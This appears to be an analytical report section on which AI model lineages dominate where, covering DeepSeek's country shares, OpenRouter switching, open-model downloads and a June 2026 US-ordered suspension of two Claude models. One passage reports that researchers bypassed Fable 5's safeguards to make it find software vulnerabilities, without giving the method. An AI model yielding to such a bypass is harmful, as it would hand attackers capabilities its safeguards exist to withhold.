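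Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the world's AI use takes place on isolated networks. Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract gives a rough sense of scale for one developer. Engadget put the company's quarterly revenue at $11.5 billion in August 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount in a single year, it would have provided about 0.4 per cent of revenue at that rate. A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about a fourteenth as large, the same spending would have provided about 6 per cent.

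Revenue can understate use, however. Anthropic also offered its services to federal agencies for $1, according to Albergotti. Some military use comes through contractors such as Palantir, which operates Maven, so payments for it may not appear in a developer's own government contracts.

The number of chips is another possible measure. If a hundred isolated networks each ran ten copies of Kimi K3 on 32 chips per copy, they would need 32,000 chips in total, about a twentieth of the H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November. The number of networks is invented, but the example suggests that many closed networks could run large models without using much of the world's AI hardware.

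A gatekeeper's decision can still affect much more business than its own network provides. Anthropic's lawyers said a ban would cost the company billions of dollars in revenue, many times the value of the Pentagon contract. The order also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon, and some contractors might find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to keep two systems.

Isolated networks alone would probably be too small a market to pay for a lineage's next release. Even $200 million a year is well short of the billions that the Tony Blair Institute estimates frontier models cost to develop, so a government would have to pay for much of the development.

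## Which models are used where

Most people reach AI models over the open internet, where nobody has to certify each version, though a provider or a government may still block access. In late 2025 the Chinese lineage DeepSeek had most of the users in a few countries and hardly any in many others. By contrast, on services where customers can easily switch between models, the leading model has changed more than once since 2023.

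### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. AP's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds estimates of about 25 per cent for Iran, 23 per cent for Syria, and 11 to 14 per cent for several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda. The share was low in North America and Europe and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

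A large share of a small market may not amount to many people. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's country statistics, estimates how many working-age people use AI. Multiplying that estimate by DeepSeek's market share gives a rough idea of how many of them use DeepSeek, if market share means the share of AI users. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, and China's figure is an average over months when use was growing fast.

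| Country | DeepSeek's market share | Working-age people using AI | Working-age people using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| Belarus | 56% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Russia | 43% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Cuba | 49% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Iran | 25% | 9.6% | 2.4% |

In the United Arab Emirates, 64 per cent of working-age people used AI, so a model with a 5 per cent market share there would reach about the same proportion of the population as DeepSeek does in Russia with 43 per cent.

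The country shares are now about a year old. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) announced an edition for the first quarter of 2026, which put AI use at 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population, but the announcement gives no new shares for DeepSeek. In September 2026 the Thai news agency InfoQuest reported 18.8 per cent for the second quarter.

### How Microsoft counts users

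Microsoft's data come mainly from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share diagnostic information. Misra and colleagues calculate the share of these users who visit any of 19 AI services. They multiply that share by an estimate of how many people in each country have a computer or tablet, then scale the result up for phones using the country's ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic. According to Our World in Data, which republishes the indicator, a person counts as an AI user after a single visit.

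Microsoft doesn't explain how it then estimates DeepSeek's market share, but it presumably uses the same records. If so, the estimate covers only DeepSeek's remote service and would not include a company in Belarus that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server.

The estimates may also miss phone use. If Microsoft scales up every service in a country by the same factor, the adjustment doesn't change each service's market share, which is still its share on Windows computers. DeepSeek's real share would then be higher than the estimate wherever people mostly use it on phones.

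In China, by contrast, Microsoft's count probably overstates DeepSeek's share. The 19 services include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao or Moonshot's Kimi. If DeepSeek had 89 of every 100 users that Microsoft counted, and Doubao had as many users as DeepSeek, adding Doubao would cut DeepSeek's share to 89 out of 189, or 47 per cent. Chinese lineages would still hold nearly the whole market, so the omission matters less for whether borders separate Chinese from American models than for whether one lineage dominates within China.

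Misra and colleagues also warn that their data are limited for Russia, Iran and, in part, China, three of the five countries in the table. Where few users share data, as in parts of Europe, they blend the local figure with the world average. If a country's sharing rate is half the average, the two figures get equal weight. If 40 per cent of that country's sample used AI and the world average were 15 per cent, the published figure would be 27.5 per cent. A similar adjustment to DeepSeek's shares would make European countries look closer to the world average than they are.

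Microsoft also has a commercial stake in the subject. It sells its own assistant, Copilot, which is one of the 19 services, and has invested heavily in OpenAI. AP notes that Microsoft benefits from wider AI adoption and banned its own employees from using DeepSeek. A report that Chinese models are gaining ground abroad could help American companies argue for government support. None of this shows that the numbers are wrong, but nobody outside Microsoft can check the records. Large errors would not remove the broad contrast between 40 or 50 per cent in some countries and a few per cent in others, but they might change the order of Belarus, Cuba and Russia.

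### Why DeepSeek leads in some countries

Microsoft says DeepSeek did best in places where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. Some of those restrictions come from the American side. OpenAI, for instance, has long left China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran off its list of supported countries. China's government also blocks ChatGPT and requires public chatbots to get official approval. American companies could drop their own restrictions and still be shut out of China, though doing so might be enough to let them into Belarus.

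People can get past these barriers, and the barriers don't always favour DeepSeek. If the estimates for Iran and Syria are roughly right, other services have about three-quarters of the market there, possibly including American ones that people reach through an intermediary. In Russia, Microsoft also tracks the domestic assistants Alice and GigaChat. Keeping ChatGPT out makes room for Russian lineages as well as a Chinese one, DeepSeek, which has 43 per cent of the Russian market.

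DeepSeek also differs from the survivors in the earlier examples because its position in Belarus and Cuba doesn't come from being local. It is as foreign there as ChatGPT. A lineage can apparently find refuge far from home, in any country that stronger rivals have left or can't enter.

Several Western governments, including those of Australia, Germany and the United States, have in turn restricted DeepSeek, citing security risks, according to AP. These restrictions can't fully explain its low share in rich countries, because its share was just as low in Israel and South Korea, where Microsoft thinks established services already met people's needs.

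South Korea shows how quickly a language barrier can disappear. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. GPT-4o became available to all users in April 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August. By the end of the year, South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. Microsoft attributes this to government policy and a craze for AI-generated pictures as well as better Korean. A Korean lineage whose main advantage was its command of Korean would have lost most of that advantage through a foreign competitor's ordinary product releases.

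Price also matters. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, which helps in poor countries, but ChatGPT has a free version too, so price alone seems unlikely to produce shares near 50 per cent. The African estimates give this some support. Incomes there are low and Huawei has promoted DeepSeek through partnerships with telecom companies, yet DeepSeek's share is at most 14 per cent in the countries AP lists. If American services are easier to reach in those countries than in Cuba or Belarus, the gap of 35 points or more suggests that restricted access has a larger effect than price and promotion together. The comparison is crude because the countries differ in many other ways.

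The remaining explanation is default installation. AP reports that DeepSeek's prevalence in many places correlated with its being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Default installation would resemble the outside supply h in the patch model, since each phone sold brings the service to another person whether or not anyone nearby uses it. But Chinese phones also sell well where people have less money and where American companies are less active, so a correlation across countries can't isolate the effect of the phones. Comparing owners of different phone brands within the same country would be more informative.

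After DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025, the share of working-age people in China using AI rose from 8 to 20 per cent within months, while in the United States it stayed at about 25 per cent. Most of the new users had apparently used none of the tracked services before, so much of DeepSeek's early growth in China filled what the patch model calls empty patches. DeepSeek also seems to have displaced some rivals. Its 89 per cent share of a market of that size would leave the other tracked services with about 2 per cent of the working-age population, compared with up to 8 per cent before.

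### Switching models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter offers hundreds of models, and programmers who use it can often switch between them by changing one name in their code. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, focusing on the year to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenRouter gains if customers believe they need several models.

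Figures for the Chinese share of this traffic differ widely. Aubakirova and colleagues put Chinese open-weight models at 13 per cent of tokens in an average week, rising from 1.2 per cent in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Lambert and Brand give 72.7 per cent for January 2026. Both use OpenRouter's data, but Lambert and Brand count only the ten most used open models each month, which leaves out Claude, Gemini and the main GPT models.

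The two can be reconciled. Open models had about a third of all tokens by late 2025. If Chinese developers had 72.7 per cent of that third, they had about 24 per cent of the total, which fits the weekly figures. Most of the rest went to closed models, mainly American ones. A claim that Chinese models have 70 per cent of OpenRouter may therefore be based only on open-model tokens.

Over the year, open models from outside China averaged 13.7 per cent of weekly tokens, slightly more than Chinese open models. But among the ten open-model developers with the most traffic that year, Chinese companies served 69 per cent of the tokens. The figures differ because the weekly average includes developers outside the top ten and gives a quiet week in 2024 the same weight as a busy one in late 2025, when traffic was much higher and Chinese models had a larger share.

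The leaders changed quickly. In Lambert and Brand's top-ten data, Meta's share peaked at 37.4 per cent in January 2025 and was zero by August, which means only that no Meta model was still in the top ten. DeepSeek reached 75.6 per cent in June 2025, then fell to 31.1 per cent by January 2026 as other Chinese models took its users. Aubakirova and colleagues found that by late 2025 no open model consistently had more than about a quarter of open-model tokens.

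Chinese models went from 2.8 to 72.7 per cent of the top-ten traffic in 14 months, so the ratio of their share to everyone else's grew about 92-fold. Under the earlier takeover formula, that implies a growth advantage s of 3.9 per year, enough to take a competitor from 1 to 99 per cent in 2.4 years. But no single lineage had this advantage. DeepSeek supplied much of the early growth but was losing share to other Chinese lineages by the end.

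About 40 per cent of customers who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active on the same model five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these customers stayed because the model could do something no earlier one could, and they had built their software around it. Groups that joined later left faster. No group of Llama 4 Maverick users stayed in large numbers. Some people who had stopped using DeepSeek's models came back after trying others.

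Even 40 per cent retention after five months is low. If customers left at a constant rate, the average stay would be about five and a half months, much shorter than the two years assumed in the patch examples. Departures usually slow once the least committed customers have gone, so the true average is probably longer. These customers also chose a service designed for switching, and a hospital or a bank would behave differently.

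Consumer apps seem to be in between. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* cites estimates by the analytics company Sensor Tower that put ChatGPT's market share at 46.4 per cent in May 2026, Gemini's at 27.7 and Claude's at 10.3. ChatGPT had been losing share since September 2025 and first dropped below half in March. EMARKETER attributes the decline partly to competitors that can build an assistant into their own search engines, office software and operating systems. Default placement helps Google in open markets much as it may help DeepSeek on Huawei phones.

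### Two changes of lead in downloads

The lead in downloads has changed hands more slowly. According to Lambert and Brand, Europe led after ChatGPT's release, entirely because of two early Mistral models, and the United States then took the lead, starting with Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. Chinese models passed American models in total downloads in the summer of 2025. In each period, the leading region had more than half of the downloads and more than half of the new derivatives, which are models that other people adapt from published weights.

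| Region | Downloads by March 2025 | Share | Downloads by March 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 29% | 1,150 million | 56% |
| United States | 177 million | 52% | 723 million | 36% |
| Europe | 65 million | 19% | 163 million | 8% |

Europe's total grew two and a half times in the same year that its share fell by more than half. The loss of share was hard to see from the total because the whole market was growing. The same can happen in the patch model when the number of patches rises.

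Cumulative download totals also lag. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones on Lambert and Brand's two performance measures in late 2024, about eight months before Chinese models took the lead in cumulative downloads. A small lead in quality was followed by a large lead in adoption, and Lambert and Brand's explanation is that people choosing among free models usually take the best one. That is close to the patch model's assumption that the stronger competitor wins wherever it arrives.

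Most of the Chinese lead belongs to one lineage, Alibaba's Qwen, which had 942 million of the 1,150 million Chinese downloads. Qwen also accounted for 69 per cent of all new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1 per cent two years earlier. All Chinese developers together had 70 per cent that month. The leading lineage among people who adapt open models has changed twice, but these people are now more concentrated on one lineage than OpenRouter's customers are. It is too early to say whether Qwen's lead will end as Mistral's and Llama's did.

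Llama still supplied about 11 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, half a year after it dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. An old model with good documentation and thousands of existing adaptations can remain useful to people who modify weights long after it has stopped being a good choice for people who pay for a model's output.

Lineages also separate by model size. DeepSeek had 47 per cent of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters, while Qwen had 44 per cent among those below 10 billion. Both developers are Chinese and publish their weights, so national borders do not explain this division.

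### Fast colonisers or cheaper substitutes

On OpenRouter, every customer can reach every model equally easily, and a new closed model can spread as quickly as an open one. If weaker open models still keep a third of the tokens there, it is unlikely to be because they reach new users before the best closed models do. OpenRouter therefore offers little support for the idea that cheap open models survive the way weak but fast competitors do in the patch model.

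Downloads are a better test of speed, although they exclude closed models. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as its comparison model after a week and 20 times as many after six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 started at 1.6 times and reached 9.6 times after three months. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below its comparison model throughout. Fast spread is therefore not limited to Chinese developers or to companies without a strong closed model.

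Differences in what people use the models for look like a better explanation. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, programming and other technical work made up more than 80 per cent of Claude's tokens, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. Google's models had a broader mix that included translation and science. This resembles species sorting, with tasks in place of habitats.

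The sorting is incomplete, since 40 to 60 per cent of Qwen's tokens also went to programming, where it competes directly with Claude. It can also change quickly. Programming often exceeded 80 per cent of the traffic to xAI's models until late November 2025, when free access through consumer apps brought in different users. An automatic classifier assigned the categories using the start of about one prompt in 400, drawn only from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

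Budgets probably matter as much as tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models do best in high-volume uses where customers are sensitive to cost, such as roleplay. Token shares therefore overstate these lineages' revenue. If Chinese open models had 30 per cent of tokens at an invented price of $0.50 per million, and the rest cost $3 on average, the Chinese models would receive only about 7 per cent of the spending. The share of spending matters more to a developer that has to pay for its next training run, and the developer may not receive even that share where another company hosts the weights.

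How far open models trail the best closed ones should also affect which tasks they get. Kimi K3 did worse than Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests, and Aubakirova and colleagues say closed models set the upper limit of performance. Suppose the leading closed models became capable of new tasks at a steady rate over two years, and open models became capable of the same tasks six months later. Open models could then do three-quarters of those tasks, usually for less money. Yet closed models still processed about two-thirds of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025. Either many customers pay extra for reliability or out of habit, or the newest tasks, such as long programming jobs, use far more tokens than the older ones.

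If the second explanation is right, weaker lineages could lose traffic even if the lag stays the same, because tasks that only the leader can do would make up more of the total. A shorter lag would have the opposite effect. In that case, the cheap lineages' survival depends much more on time and price than on distance.

### How much of this is due to location

The data suggest that countries differ sharply in which lineages they use where access to American services is restricted, and that the leading lineage changes every year or so where customers can choose freely and switch easily. No lineage has kept a monopoly under those freer conditions, although Qwen currently comes close among derivative models.

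OpenRouter can't be used to check the first statement because it is barely used in the countries concerned. About 83 per cent of its tokens are in English, 5 per cent in simplified Chinese and 2.5 per cent in Russian. Asian customers' share of spending rose from about 13 to 31 per cent in a year, which does show the market spreading geographically, but that share is based on where customers are billed and doesn't identify which lineages earn the money.

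The difference between countries does not prove that barriers cause it, either. The restricted countries also tend to be poorer or politically closer to China, and their people own different phones. Some of them might prefer DeepSeek even if ChatGPT were easily available. Microsoft's market-share figures would look the same whether barriers were keeping out a stronger rival or DeepSeek suited local users better.

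The turnover on open platforms is just as ambiguous. It could mean that nothing protects a weaker lineage once switching is easy, as the argument about easy copying predicts. It could equally mean that developers improve their models so fast that no developer stays ahead long enough to exclude the others. Stable shares wouldn't distinguish these explanations either, because Hastings and colleagues proved that a competition–colonization tradeoff can reproduce any set of shares. Distinguishing them requires a case in which access to a leading model changes abruptly while the users, their incomes and their phones stay the same.

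## When a border closed: the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two new Claude models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide for about 18 days. Users abruptly lost access to a leading model while their incomes and phones stayed the same. This was close to a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition much as a researcher might do on purpose. But the suspension was short, affected only part of one lineage and left no country with normal access for comparison.

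### Off within hours

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, while only a few trusted partners working on cyberdefence had Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. National Law Review calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

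The order separated people by nationality rather than location. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were off late the same evening, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026). If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept Fable 5, and researchers could have compared their later choices with those of foreign users.

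The shutdown was quick because customers used the models only as a remote service. If the models had been open-weight, the government could have ordered American hosts to stop running them, and the hosts' customers would have lost access until they found a host elsewhere. But an organisation abroad that had already downloaded the weights and had its own chips could have kept using them. For the largest open models, which few organisations can run themselves, such an order could still affect many users.

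The US government's order may also have withheld little that foreigners could not get elsewhere. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the safeguards on Fable 5, a hosted model, and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

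### How access returned

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to help work out standards for later models. It also promised government evaluators earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

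Fable 5 returned with slight changes. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic later extended that date to 19 July. Willison links the extension to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considers to be in the same class. Any comparison of usage before and after the closure therefore also reflects changes in the product, its price and its competitors.

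### Which rivals gained

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an independent blog post, used OpenRouter's data to calculate each developer's weekly share of prompt tokens, the text that customers send to models. The table adds up the post's figures for five Chinese developers.

| Share of prompt tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
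| Five Chinese developers together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.2, included above | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The table gives little support for the post's conclusion that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The combined Chinese share was slightly lower at the end of June than at the start, and DeepSeek's share alone fell from 28.9 to 22.1 per cent. The table doesn't show which models users switched between, so GLM-5.2 could have taken all of its traffic from other Chinese models while Anthropic's customers went elsewhere.

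The rise of the GLM lineage was also smaller than it looks. The post's weekly figures appear to leave out GLM-5.1, the previous version, which handled about 63 billion prompt tokens a day in early June. With GLM-5.1 included, the lineage's share of the traffic rose from roughly 2 per cent to 7 per cent.

The size of Anthropic's loss depends on the starting week. Its share fell by 3.1 percentage points measured from the week of Fable 5's launch, but by 1.5 points measured from the week before. Its traffic rose by a fifth from before the launch, to about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, because OpenRouter as a whole had grown. The totals are uncertain. The post gives about 29 trillion tokens for the week to 15 June, while Digital Today cites an OpenRouter figure of 47.1 trillion. The post's count leaves out the models' answers, but that may not explain the whole difference.

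Daily figures are more useful for finding the cause. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM's traffic was 50 billion tokens, below its level before the order. It rose to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when the company released the weights. The increase began with the new model, four days after the order. Developers did not move to the existing GLM model in large numbers when they lost Fable 5, though the loss may have made them more willing to try GLM-5.2.

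Chinese models were also ahead on OpenRouter long before June. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported that they had 61 per cent of its tokens in February. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, writes that their share of usage began rising in March, from "a small fraction" to more than half. The accounts conflict over when the rise began, but both put it months before the order.

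Other changes in June make it harder to isolate the effect of the closure. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, so another leading model was also largely unavailable. Some American companies changed how they charged for their models. The order removed Claude's strongest model from every patch, but Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a Fable 5 customer could switch to Opus 4.8 without leaving the Claude lineage.

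Ordinary competition would have changed little in 18 days. Chinese models' rise in OpenRouter's top-ten traffic implied a growth advantage of 3.9 per year. At that rate, a rival with 5 per cent of a market would have 6 per cent after 18 days. GLM-5.2 grew far faster because it was new, and many developers try a new model in its first weeks.

### After Fable 5 came back

The cloud company Vercel runs AI Gateway, a service that, like OpenRouter, lets customers switch models easily. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in its first four days, before the closure, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8.

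When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). But nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. This figure doesn't show how many early users came back. If 1,000 teams used Fable 5 in July, 100 of them were early users, who could have been all of an original 100 or a tenth of an original 1,000. New teams also had all of July to try the model, compared with a few days in June.

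For Anthropic as a whole, any setback was brief. Its share of spending on AI Gateway was 65 per cent in May, 61 in June and 65 in July. The June figure was about the same as April's, before Fable 5 existed, so the order may not explain the dip. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, based on spending data from an American payments company, found that 43.5 per cent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 points from June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported a further rise to 43.8 per cent in August.

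Hammond (2026), in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June and attributes this largely to the order. Growth then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

Fable 5 sold less well than Anthropic's earlier top models. It made up 11.4 per cent of businesses' spending on Anthropic models in Ramp's July data. Ramp blames the price, which was about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysts and investors told Hammond that political uncertainty had become less important to customers than price and performance. A lasting loss of trust would be hard to separate from the effect of the high price.

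GLM-5.2's gains seem to have lasted into July. Open-weight developers' share of spending on AI Gateway rose from under 4 per cent in June to 8.6 per cent in July, and Z.AI and Moonshot accounted for more than 90 per cent of that growth. Open-weight developers' share of tokens rose from 29 to 36 per cent, but it had gained an average of nine points a month between April and June, so its growth did not speed up after the closure. Both Chinese developers kept gaining while Fable 5 was available, which suggests that their gains didn't depend on its absence.

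None of these figures show whether European customers moved to a European lineage. Ramp covers American businesses, and Mistral isn't among the eight developers in the OpenRouter analysis.

### Europe's plans and purchases

European politicians reacted strongly. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published three days after the order, argued that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer a hypothetical risk. The council proposed expanding European research on frontier models, attracting engineers from abroad, and securing enough computing power for European alternatives so that American companies don't take it all. It wanted public policy to support demand for European AI as well as supply.

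Some of the plans that officials cited after the order predated it. The European Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days earlier. According to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, and one of its proposed laws would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission had not settled how to pay for the package. Under the proposed rules, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement.

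Mistral had the most to gain, since it sells open-weight models that customers can run themselves. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had warned in 2025 against letting another country decide whether a model stays on. After the order, Mistral's new marketing chief thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why the company was in such an interesting position. These remarks describe an opportunity but don't show that Mistral gained customers. Mensch also conceded that Mistral did not yet have the best language models, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*.

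Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion, nearly double its value nine months earlier. France had pledged to give every civil servant an assistant based on Mistral's models. The firmest commitment was a five-year deal to supply AI for France's nuclear operations. Mistral had signed it by 17 June, five days after the order, so negotiations had almost certainly started before Fable 5 went offline. The pledge and the funding round would not add computing power until someone bought and installed the chips.

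Many private companies were less interested in buying European. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* points to agreements that France's Thales and Spain's Telefónica made with Google Cloud in May, but these came before the order, so they aren't evidence of how the companies responded to it. The German software company SAP argued in June that fully local infrastructure might be neither feasible nor desirable. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, said most European businesses were putting AI adoption and performance ahead of full sovereignty.

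Their position makes sense if closures are short and rare. If one like June's happened every five years, a customer would be without its best model about 1 per cent of the time, and having an older Claude model available would reduce the loss further. Using a clearly weaker model every day to avoid that would usually be a greater loss. The calculation changes if a closure could last for years or cover a developer's whole lineage. A hospital or power station may not be able to tolerate even a short interruption.

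Companies can also protect themselves by using several suppliers. Siemens uses American and European models as well as DeepSeek and Qwen, while Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. A weaker lineage can then survive as a backup in the same company as a stronger one, without needing a country of its own, but only if the company keeps paying for it or runs its weights often enough to know that they work.

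The order may affect investment for longer than it affects usage. Customers could return to Fable 5 as soon as Anthropic switched it back on, but someone planning a data centre has to consider the risk of another suspension over the next decade. That risk probably looks higher than it did before June, even though the government withdrew the order. This concern would help a European lineage only if governments and investors paid for chips and training, and if the resulting models were good enough that customers kept using them while Claude was available.
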